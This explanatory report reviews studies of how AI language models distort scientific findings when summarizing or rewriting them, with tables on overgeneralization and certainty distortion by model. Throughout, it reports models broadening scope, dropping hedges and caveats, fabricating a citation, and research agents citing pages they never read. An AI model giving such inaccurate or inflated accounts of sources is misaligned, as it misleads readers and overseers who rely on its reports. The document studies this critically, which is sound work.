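# How scientific and technical findings change meaning when AI explains them to other fields and audiences

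## What does it mean for a finding to keep its meaning when it is retold?

Most people learn about scientific and technical findings from retellings such as press releases, news stories, reviews, briefings and, increasingly, text written by AI. A *language model* is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes summaries, explanations and answers. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), over a billion people use such systems each week.

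To retell a finding, the model receives a request and a *source text*, which is the paper, abstract or report it should convey. It then predicts the most probable continuation of that input, as *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* describes. This basic procedure does not compare the new text with the source unless a developer or user adds that step. Summarizing requires fewer words and simplifying requires easier ones. Explaining a finding to another field is harder because the model has to replace one discipline's vocabulary and background knowledge with another's.

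In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with a scientific or technical background in other disciplines preferred the model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. Stacked nouns, unexplained abbreviations and specialist terms most often gave them trouble. But a model can change the meaning even when asked for a narrow edit. Abdulhai and colleagues gave Claude Haiku a student essay on self-driving cars, an expert's comments on it and an instruction to correct only the grammar. The student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps".

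### The parts of a finding

A finding contains several claims, and a retelling can change one without changing the others. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared papers with human-written news stories and tweets about them. One paper described a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and dieting or unhealthy weight control among adolescents. The public version was about parents and kids, and it suggested that talking about weight could cause eating disorders. The report covered more people than the paper and turned a correlation into a cause, but it also sounded less sure, because it said only that the causal link "could" exist. A single score for exaggeration would not distinguish these changes in scope, causality and certainty.

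Six parts are worth keeping apart.

The *scope* of a claim is the people, conditions, doses, places and times to which it applies. An *overgeneralization* is a retelling whose claim has wider scope than the claim in the source text. A change in grammar alone can cause this. A *generic* is a claim about a whole category with no quantity stated, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", an example from *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026). Another example from that paper, that people benefit from a Mediterranean diet, could refer to some people, many people or everyone. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) also counts a change from "was effective" to "is effective" as widening the scope, because the present tense no longer describes a particular sample.

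*Expressed certainty* is how sure a text sounds about a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. Writers lower it with *hedges* such as "may" or "suggests". A *certainty distortion* is a change in expressed certainty during a rewrite that was meant to preserve meaning. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as c(rewrite) − c(source), where c is the certainty that a text expresses on a scale from 0 to 1, so a positive value means that the rewrite sounds surer. In one case from the paper, a radiology report offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but a paraphrase by the model Qwen3 (8B) attributed the space to the disease without a hedge. A doctor relying on the paraphrase might start treating the disease too early.

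*Causal force* is the kind of link claimed in a finding, either that two things merely occur together or that one causes the other. *Causal overstatement* is stating or implying causation when the study shows only an association.

The *size of effect* is how much difference something makes and what that difference is measured against. "Reduces risk" could describe a large reduction or a trivial one.

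A *caveat* is a stated limit, exception, side effect or condition that a reader needs in order to use a finding properly.

Finally, the technical terms must keep their sense. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to check answers from Mixtral, an older open model, about papers they had written. When asked about "BVI noise", the model expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem", a term from mathematics. In aeroacoustics, the study of noise from moving air, BVI stands for blade vortex interaction. The model's explanation followed from the wrong meaning and was consistent enough that an outsider might have believed it.

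### One trial conclusion and one model sentence

Dulaglutide is a once-weekly injection that doctors use to lower blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. A trial published in 2022 randomly assigned 154 young people to a placebo, a 0.75 mg dose or a 1.5 mg dose for 26 weeks, as Gujral and Rapaport (2022) describe in *Pediatric diabetes update*. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the trial's published conclusion with a sentence from LLaMA 3.3 70B, one of ten models whose summaries they tested. The model's sentence described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood-sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes.

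| Part | Trial's conclusion | Model's sentence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: patients | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Youths with type 2 diabetes | Age group and disease survive; other treatment dropped |
| Scope: dose | 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg, once a week | None given | Lost |
| Scope: time | Through 26 weeks, past tense | No period, present tense | Widened |
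| Expressed certainty | No hedge | No hedge | Unchanged for blood sugar |
| Causal force | The drug improved control | The drug improves control | Survives |
| Size of effect | Better than placebo, no figure | "Effective", no figure | Comparison lost |
| Caveats | No effect on body-mass index (BMI) | None; "safe" added | Lost, with a new claim in its place |
| Technical terms | Glycemic control | Glycemic control | Wording survives |

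Some of what the retelling keeps is justified. Random assignment supports a causal claim, so the model's statement that the drug improves blood-sugar control is not an overstatement.

Leaving out "26 weeks" matters because glycated hemoglobin, the trial's main marker of long-term blood sugar, tended to rise again during follow-up after week 26, according to Gujral and Rapaport. They mention rapid progression of the underlying disease as a possible reason, and add that the drop in fasting blood sugar lasted through 52 weeks. A reader who takes "is effective" to mean lastingly effective therefore goes beyond the evidence on glycated hemoglobin.

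The word "effective" also omits the size of the effect, which was a difference from placebo of 1.4 percentage points of glycated hemoglobin (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.9). The term "glycemic control" survives word for word, but a newcomer may take it to mean that the diabetes is under control. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes*, a review of this class of drugs, reports that 51% of the treated participants got below the 7% mark for glycated hemoglobin, against 14% on placebo, so about half of the treated group remained at or above that mark.

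The word "safe" has some basis, since the trial did assess safety, but it leaves out that nausea, vomiting and diarrhea were more common on the drug, though mostly mild and brief.

The whole comparison is between individual sentences, so the table can overstate how much a reader of the full summary loses. For example, a summary might leave the dose out of its last line but give it in its second.

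A human retelling of the same trial had a different flaw. The American Diabetes Association's press release, *Data Shows Potential Breakthrough Treatment Option for Glucose Management in Adolescents*, reports the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the absence of an effect on BMI. But it overstates the result with the phrase "potential breakthrough", which appears in the headline and in a quotation from Silva Arslanian, who presented the trial's results.

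### Fabrication, distortion and omission

A model fabricates when it adds something that has no basis in the source text. Mixtral did so in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' test when it cited page 13 of a ten-page article. A model distorts when it alters something in the source. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, report that an AI summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve moderate when a cardiologist had recorded it as "severe". A model omits when it leaves something out, and what remains can still be correct. When an engineer asked Mixtral how his team had tested a microphone array before putting it to use, it correctly answered that only 8 of 185 microphones had needed replacing, but left out the main test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons. The engineer called the answer "accurate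 but incomplete".

Researchers define these types of error differently, which makes their error rates hard to compare. Many use "hallucination" for both fabrication and distortion, and Kahl and colleagues classify the heart-valve case as a hallucination. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses ten error types for summaries of financial texts, including separate ones for invented details, invented causes and overgeneralization. It classifies a dropped hedge as an omission of qualifiers. That fairly describes what the model did, but the result is a distortion because removing "may" from a sentence changes its claim. It seems best to classify such cases by the claim the reader ends up with.

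The distinction also affects what a checker should look for. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), four models answered structured questions about 24 cancer research papers. Hallucinations were rare, and the answers of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano agreed with those of specialists about as well as the specialists agreed with one another. The models did worse at appraising methods and spotting contradictions within a paper. Someone who checks a retelling of this quality only for invented facts will find few, and may conclude too quickly that it is sound.

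### Faithfulness and truth

A retelling is *faithful* if it agrees with its source text, whether or not the source is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) drew this distinction between faithfulness and factual correctness before today's chatbots. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summarization errors, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odorless is unfaithful, though correct. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) calls such cases factual hallucinations.

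The dulaglutide sentence may be partly of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration has since approved the drug for patients aged 10 and over, much the same group that the model described. The sentence is still a poor account of the trial. A reader will assume the trial established everything in the summary, and will give the trial too much weight when other evidence comes along.

Sources can overstate findings too. The dulaglutide trial admitted only young people whose BMI was above the 85th percentile for their age and sex, but its conclusion omits this restriction, so even a faithful retelling would describe a somewhat wider group than the one tested. Peters and Chin-Yee deliberately set this problem aside. They took the original texts as the standard and did not assess whether the researchers' own generalizations were warranted. That is a sensible way to measure what models do, but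 readers may want more from a summary. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists commented that a summary should not carry forward "wrong information" from its source. A model that meets this demand has to depart from the source, and readers cannot tell whether it has corrected a mistake or made one unless it marks the change.

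### The reader's part

The same text can lead different readers to different beliefs. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues showed 18 one-sentence research conclusions, in varied wordings, to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. The participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". When the conclusion was a generic, psychologists rated it about a third of a point narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about half a point narrower. Experts from outside the sciences did not differ measurably from laypeople, though that group was small. Knowledge of how such studies work, more than education in general, seems to make readers infer the limits that the text leaves out.

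A generic statement that does little harm in a medical journal can mislead engineers or officials when a model copies it unchanged into an explanation for them. To keep the meaning for these readers, the model may have to add words that the original readers didn't need.

Every summary leaves things out, and by the same reasoning this is a fault only when the loss would change what the reader believes or does. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used a version of this test in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, their study of AI-written medical notes. They counted an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Doctors judged 16.7% of the omissions major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations. Leaving a detail out can sometimes even improve a summary. The headache specialists, for example, objected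 to summaries that included doses studied in trials but never approved by regulators.

By this test, how much the dulaglutide sentence loses depends on who is reading. A specialist who prescribes the drug loses little, because they will look up the dose anyway. A parent who has heard that drugs of this type help adults lose weight needs to know that BMI did not change. A health official deciding whether to pay for the drug needs the words "compared with placebo", because the trial did not test the drug against the alternatives the same money could buy.

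That official is an *overseer*, a person responsible for approving, directing or stopping technical work that they cannot fully check. Overseers often read at the end of a *transmission chain*, a series of retellings in which each is based only on the one before. A researcher's AI assistant might leave the trial's 26-week duration out of a summary because the researcher already knows the trial. If a second model then turns that summary into a briefing for the official, it won't have the duration to include.

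## Do AI summaries make findings sound broader than they were?

AI summaries often make findings sound broader than they were, at least for medical research and the models in use up to early 2025. The main evidence comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, whose collection of 4,900 AI-written summaries includes the dulaglutide sentence. For at least half of the ten models they tested, the summaries contained broad conclusions more often than the source texts did, by more than chance would explain. People disagree about how many of those cases should count as errors, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current models.

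### What Peters and Chin-Yee did

They took the 25 most recent research abstracts, counting back from December 2023, from each of eight leading journals. Four were general medical journals, such as *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and four were multidisciplinary, such as *Nature* and *Science*. The models produced 4,300 summaries from these 200 abstracts. The other 600 summaries were of 100 full-length clinical articles from the same medical journals.

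The study began in January 2024 with four models already in wide use: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 the researchers added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Most of the figures below come from a plain request to summarize the text. They also tried two more elaborate prompts, and the one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common.

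Two coders checked the statements of results in every source text and summary for three markers. A text's conclusion counted as "generalized" if they found at least one marker and "restricted" if they found none.

One marker of a broadened finding was generic wording, which turns a result about the people in an experiment into a claim about people in general. For example, an abstract reported that disinformation had harmed "participants' climate change beliefs", and ChatGPT-4 wrote that it "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change".

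AI summaries can also make a finding sound broader by putting it in the present tense. In a trial of caffeinated coffee, drinking it "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats of one kind than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

The last marker was advice to act. In one abstract, the researchers wrote that their findings "have immediate implications for government communicators", but they didn't say what communicators should do. Claude 2 wrote that communicators "should consider" more formal designs for their messages.

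A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from a model, recoded 100 of them. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Peters and Chin-Yee describe only this coder as blind to the source, but such high agreement makes it unlikely that bias in the main coding explains much of the result.

### Two ways of counting

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries of them. The study's net count is the difference, 45.

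Changes in opposite directions cancel out in a net count, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared each summary with its own source. ChatGPT-4o broadened a restricted conclusion in 48 cases and narrowed a generalized one in 3, which gives the same net increase of 45. For some other models, more of the changes cancel out. Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13, but the total number of generalized conclusions fell only from 108 in the sources to 105 in the summaries.

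The table gives the results for the 100 medical abstracts, the only ones that all ten models summarized. Peters and Chin-Yee do not report text-by-text counts for the older models on these abstracts alone.

| Model | Summaries with generalized conclusions | Net count | Broadened | Narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | −1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 14 | – | – |
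| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 21 | 26 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 26 | 29 | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 30 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | 31 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 45 | 48 | 3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 69 | 71 | 2 |

These percentages understate how often the worst models broadened conclusions that weren't already generalized. Twenty abstracts had generalized conclusions to begin with, so the models could broaden only the other 80. ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of those, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 89%.

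Peters and Chin-Yee's odds ratios, 9 for ChatGPT-4o and 39 for LLaMA 3.3, can sound more dramatic than the counts. Generalized conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts and 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, a little more than three times the share. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without, which gives 20/80, or 0.25, for the abstracts and 65/35, or about 1.9, for the summaries. The raw odds ratio is about 7. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that also accounts for differences between abstracts, prompts and settings.

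### How different were the models?

None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the source texts, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using Claude for scientific summaries. That seems fair for Claude 2 but generous for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 summaries with generalized conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, yet the paper lists it among the six models that overgeneralized significantly. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. But the researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis because they were running several, and neither model meets it. By that threshold, five models overgeneralized significantly, not six, and there is no good reason to treat Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT-4.5 differently.

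The researchers also compared AI summaries with summaries by human experts. Each of the 100 full-length medical articles had a short summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by specialists for clinicians. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect.

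The odds ratios behind that average range from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, accessed through its developer interface, to about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude model. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that specialists writing for other specialists have less reason to exaggerate a result than a university press office does, so the average doesn't compare AI with human writers in general.

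Nearly all the net broadening by the older models happened in medicine, so the evidence covers a narrower range of subjects than the eight journals suggest. Of the 108 abstracts with generalized conclusions, 20 were medical, which means 88 of the 100 non-medical abstracts were already generalized before any model summarized them. The same subtraction gives 91 generalized summaries of the non-medical abstracts for GPT-4 Turbo, 88 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 86 for Claude 2 and 83 for LLaMA 2. This doesn't mean the models were more faithful outside medicine, because there was so little left to broaden. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical texts. Patricia Thaine, who runs the AI company Private AI, says in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* that the study would have gained from testing which types of scientific claims are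 most prone to overgeneralization.

### What the score picks up

For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee break down their results for each text by marker. In every row, the total number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This is probably because they define a generic as a present-tense claim, and advice is normally in the present tense too, so a text with either of those markers also has the tense marker. The overall score therefore seems to depend on whether a text states any of its results in the present tense.

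Generic wording was the most common change. GPT-4 Turbo introduced it in 51 of 200 summaries, including some whose sources were already in the present tense. Advice to act was rare, and with the plain prompt all four older models removed it more often than they added it. LLaMA 2, for example, added advice in 5 summaries and removed it in 10. These results give little support to the worry that chatbots habitually turn findings into recommendations, though the paper has no breakdown by marker for the newer models.

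A change from past to present tense is an imperfect sign that a summary has broadened a finding. One abstract reported that among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek wrote "is associated" but kept the patient group and the comparison, so few readers would misunderstand the study. LLaMA 3.3 made a more serious change when it summarized a trial on blood clots that compared aspirin with enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug, over the 90 days after hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis. It wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective" after such operations, and left out both the 90 days and the osteoarthritis. The two sentences are counted equally, as one overgeneralization each.

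The score can also miss omitted details. If LLaMA had written that dulaglutide "was effective and safe" in youths with type 2 diabetes, the sentence would have counted as restricted, even though it left out the dose and the 26-week period. The study does not show whether false alarms or misses are more common, so its percentages are better for comparing models than for estimating how often readers get a wrong impression.

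### Is the abstract the right standard?

An abstract can itself claim too much, as the dulaglutide trial's did. Researchers call it "spin" when results are presented in a way that misleads readers about how well a treatment works, for example by extending them to other populations without justification. According to *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), manual audits have found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts from trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. *Less is More* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for scientific summarization, cites studies in which abstracts left out harms or drew stronger conclusions than the evidence supported. Peters and Chin-Yee give a perfect score to a model that copies such an abstract, and mark a model as undergeneralizing if it narrows the claim to fit the evidence.

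Grawitch makes the opposite complaint in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, arguing that abstracts are too cautious to serve as a standard for summaries. Authors write abstracts to be brief and defensible, he argues, and explain what the results might mean in the discussion section. Discussion sections routinely generalize further than most of the sentences that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as errors. He thinks a summary falls somewhere between an abstract and a discussion section, and that readers expect it to include some interpretation. The apparent bias may therefore come from comparing two different kinds of writing. He accepts that the models loosened the wording of abstracts, but thinks the study cannot distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

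Broader claims can be justified. Peters and Chin-Yee themselves say that generalizing is a necessary part of science, and that members of the public want to know what a result means for them now, not only what happened in a sample. A generic claim is also weaker than a claim about every case. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues point out in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* that "birds can fly" is true even though penguins cannot. A model may also have grounds for a broader claim that come from outside the source text. When Peters and colleagues asked models to rate generic conclusions, DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) raises the same problem for automatic fact-checking, since a check against the source alone penalizes any added content, whether it is valid knowledge or invention.

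Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated part of the objection. They answer that someone who asks only for a summary of a text is asking for that text's claims, so any change of scope is a fault in the output. The original researchers may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it.

The comparison with full-length articles also supports their case. Here the models had the whole paper, including the discussion, and their summaries were compared with the article instead of its abstract. The odds of a generalized conclusion were still 6.7 times as high in the summaries as in the articles. The expert summaries stayed close to the articles even though they belong to much the same genre as the AI ones, which weakens a reply Grawitch could make, that summaries and articles still differ in genre.

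It matters a lot whether the reader can tell whose claim it is. One abstract in the study concerned a procedure that reroutes blood through the veins of a leg with blocked arteries. The researchers found that it "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no other surgical options. DeepSeek began its sentence with "The study concluded that" and called the procedure "a safe and effective treatment option". Grawitch's defense works for a summary that reports the result and then adds its own interpretation, but not for this sentence, because DeepSeek attributed the broader claim to the researchers. The study does not count how often models do this, which would be more useful than counting tenses.

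### Have newer models become worse?

Peters and Chin-Yee reported that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones. Their clearest evidence comes from two LLaMA models, which they ran through the same kind of interface at the same setting. LLaMA 2 produced generalized conclusions in 51 of 100 medical summaries, and LLaMA 3.3 did so in 89. OpenAI's models rose from 34 to 50 to 65, but the newest one tested, ChatGPT-4.5, fell to 41. The Claude models rose from 19 to 31 to 40, though none of them differed significantly from the abstracts.

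No published study appears to have applied the same coding to models from late 2025 or 2026, so the finding that newer models did worse has no direct confirmation beyond early 2025. Indirect evidence suggests that this finding is not a general rule, but readers could easily treat it as one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation research turn a finding about particular models into a claim about AI as a whole.

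Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on two later models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the shifts did not reliably appear. He calls this check anecdotal, and it is weak because he used only one source text, Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. Its abstract already states some of its conclusions in the present tense, so a summary of it could hardly overgeneralize by the study's scoring.

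Research on related problems has mixed results. Belem and colleagues measured changes in certainty, not scope. LLaMA 3.3 again came last, changing the certainty of 49% of texts on average, while the newer gpt-5.4-nano did best, at 30%. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* found few hallucinations and distortions, all from the two smaller models and none from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. But *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 frequently inflated the strength of evidence. When asked whether a shoulder operation helps people with muscular dystrophy, GPT-5 answered "yes" instead of "no evidence", even though it acknowledged that no randomized trials existed.

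Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) came closest to testing 2026 systems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They studied research agents, which search many documents and write a long report with citations. For each conclusion in a report, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then rated the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 1 means no overstatement and 3 or more means material overstatement.

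On one set of research questions, 27% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 and 29% of those from GPT Luna 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, about 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. In the 2025 study, the Claude models had mostly stayed closer to their sources than OpenAI's models, so that study's ranking is a poor guide to which system to use now.

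Singha Roy and colleagues repeatedly found a pattern they call scope expansion. For instance, an agent wrote that models built on self-attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, need "substantially fewer parameters" and are less prone to overfitting (fitting quirks of their training data). The evidence was that some image-recognition models of this type had done well with less computing power in particular comparisons. Other self-attention models are at least as large as competing models, and some overfit more when data are scarce.

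These percentages are not comparable with Peters and Chin-Yee's, because the score combines scope with strength and the judge is fairly strict. In a check on 73 claims, a human annotator also gave 3 or more to 62% of the conclusions that the judge had rated that high. The agents had often not read what they cited. Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited, so it may never have seen the limits it left out. But when the researchers gave it the full text of those documents, about half of its conclusions still scored 3 or more, so the missing text explains only part of the problem.

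## Do AI rewrites sound more certain than their sources?

AI rewrites often sound more certain than their sources, at least with the models available in spring 2026. Most of the changes were slight, and a few models lowered certainty as often as they raised it. The main evidence comes from Belem and colleagues.

### Counting changes in certainty

Belem and colleagues report a certainty distortion rate, the share of source-and-rewrite pairs in which δ = c(rewrite) − c(source) is not zero. The example below applies it to five pairs, with the pairs and their values of c all invented.

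| Source | Rewrite | c(source) | c(rewrite) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may lower blood pressure | The drug lowers blood pressure | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| The vaccine could prevent infection | The vaccine probably prevents infection | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| We show that the coating resists rust | Results suggest that the coating resists rust | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Sleep loss appears to impair memory | Sleep loss seems to harm memory | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
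| The samples contained lead | There was lead in the samples | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Certainty changed in three of the five pairs (60%), rising in two and falling in one, for an inflation-to-deflation ratio of 2. The average change in certainty (δ) is only +0.08 because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. The 60% rate avoids this cancellation but doesn't reflect the size of each change, so replacing "could" with "probably" counts as much as dropping "may".

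In practice, nobody can read c directly from a text. One older classifier scored a finding that began "These findings suggested" at 0.997 out of 1, which left almost no room for a higher score for a version with "strongly support", which got 0.999. So Belem and colleagues compared texts in pairs. They showed GPT-5.4-mini the source and the rewrite, labeled only A and B, and asked which communicated its main finding more confidently. The model explained its reasoning and chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". The researchers then swapped the order and asked again. If the two answers favored different texts, they counted the pair as a tie.

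As a check on this judge, 129 people with at least an undergraduate degree each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. The annotators did not agree much. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was about 0.25. The model's answers matched the annotators' average somewhat better than a typical annotator's answers matched the average of the others (correlations of 0.47 and 0.34).

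With agreement that low, many pairs have no single right answer. A rate of 50% is an estimate of how often educated readers, on average, would see a difference when comparing the two texts side by side. Any one reader might disagree with the verdict on a particular sentence.

If the judge picks at random which of two equally certain texts is more certain, the rate goes up, but the ratio moves toward 1 because the errors are split evenly between rewrites and sources. In a preliminary test on 100 pairs written to be equally certain, an early version of the judge rated the rewrite more certain in 9 and the source more certain in 4. It also detected 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. The published rates are therefore probably a little too high, and comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves.

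### Results for single sentences

The researchers gave five models 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the findings as a New York Times journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news style | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-ray |
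|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The percentages are distortion rates, and the ratios compare increases in certainty with decreases.

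AI models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of scientific findings even in plain paraphrases. For example, one paper reported that the happiness from having a child "may be" strongest the first time, and Gemini wrote that it "is". Every model changed certainty more often when rewriting findings as news, and did so much more often than journalists had in their own stories about the same findings. A paper on regrowing tissue after amputation introduced its result with "These studies provide evidence that". Claude Haiku changed this to "Scientists have discovered that", while GPT-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence".

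The lower rates for X-ray reports may partly come from differences in the prompts. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings said to avoid copying phrases from the text, which pushes a model to replace even a word like "may". The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such rule, and the one for simplifying them required keeping all clinical information. These differences make the comparison between the two fields less reliable than the comparison between models.

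Most of the changes were slight. If only the judge's "clearly" answers count, the rate for news-style rewrites falls from 44–75% to 4–16%. The stricter range better reflects how often a reader would get a plainly different impression. By this count, four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. A classifier trained on human ratings also gave lower rates, 25–36% for paraphrased findings.

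Shortening a text can remove its hedges, but that doesn't explain all of the added certainty. Among news-style rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still made about half more certain than the source.

### Which way certainty moves

Claude Haiku, Gemini and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both scientific findings and X-ray sentences. LLaMA 3.3 raised and lowered certainty equally often on scientific findings, but lowered it more often on X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4-nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often on scientific findings, but on X-ray sentences it raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it.

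The rise in certainty could be mechanical, because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it. To test this, Belem and colleagues ranked the sources by certainty and compared the least certain quarter with the most certain. All the models except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most hedged scientific findings but lowered it for only 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the findings that were already confident. In one case, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

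The researchers also tried larger models from three of the companies. The table gives their results for news-style rewriting. The last column was calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
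| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Larger Claude models distorted certainty less, mostly because they raised it less. In the GPT family, size affected the direction of the changes more than their total, and GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. Lowering certainty is also a distortion, since it can make a well-supported risk look doubtful. But when GPT-5.4 paraphrased X-ray sentences, it raised certainty in 16% of cases and lowered it in 3%, so a model's bias on one task doesn't predict its bias on another. These experiments ran between March and May 2026 and cover none of the models released since.

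### Whole abstracts

Because people usually want a summary of more than one sentence, Belem and colleagues had the five original models paraphrase 500 abstracts from 2020 or sum up each abstract's main finding in a sentence. The judge matched each claim in the abstract with its counterpart in the new text, then compared how certain the two sounded.

Between 15% and 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty, a lower rate than for single sentences, but the changes were much more one-sided. Increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, and they outnumbered decreases in all five models, including the two whose changes had been balanced on single findings. In full X-ray findings, only 2% to 5% of the matched sentences changed.

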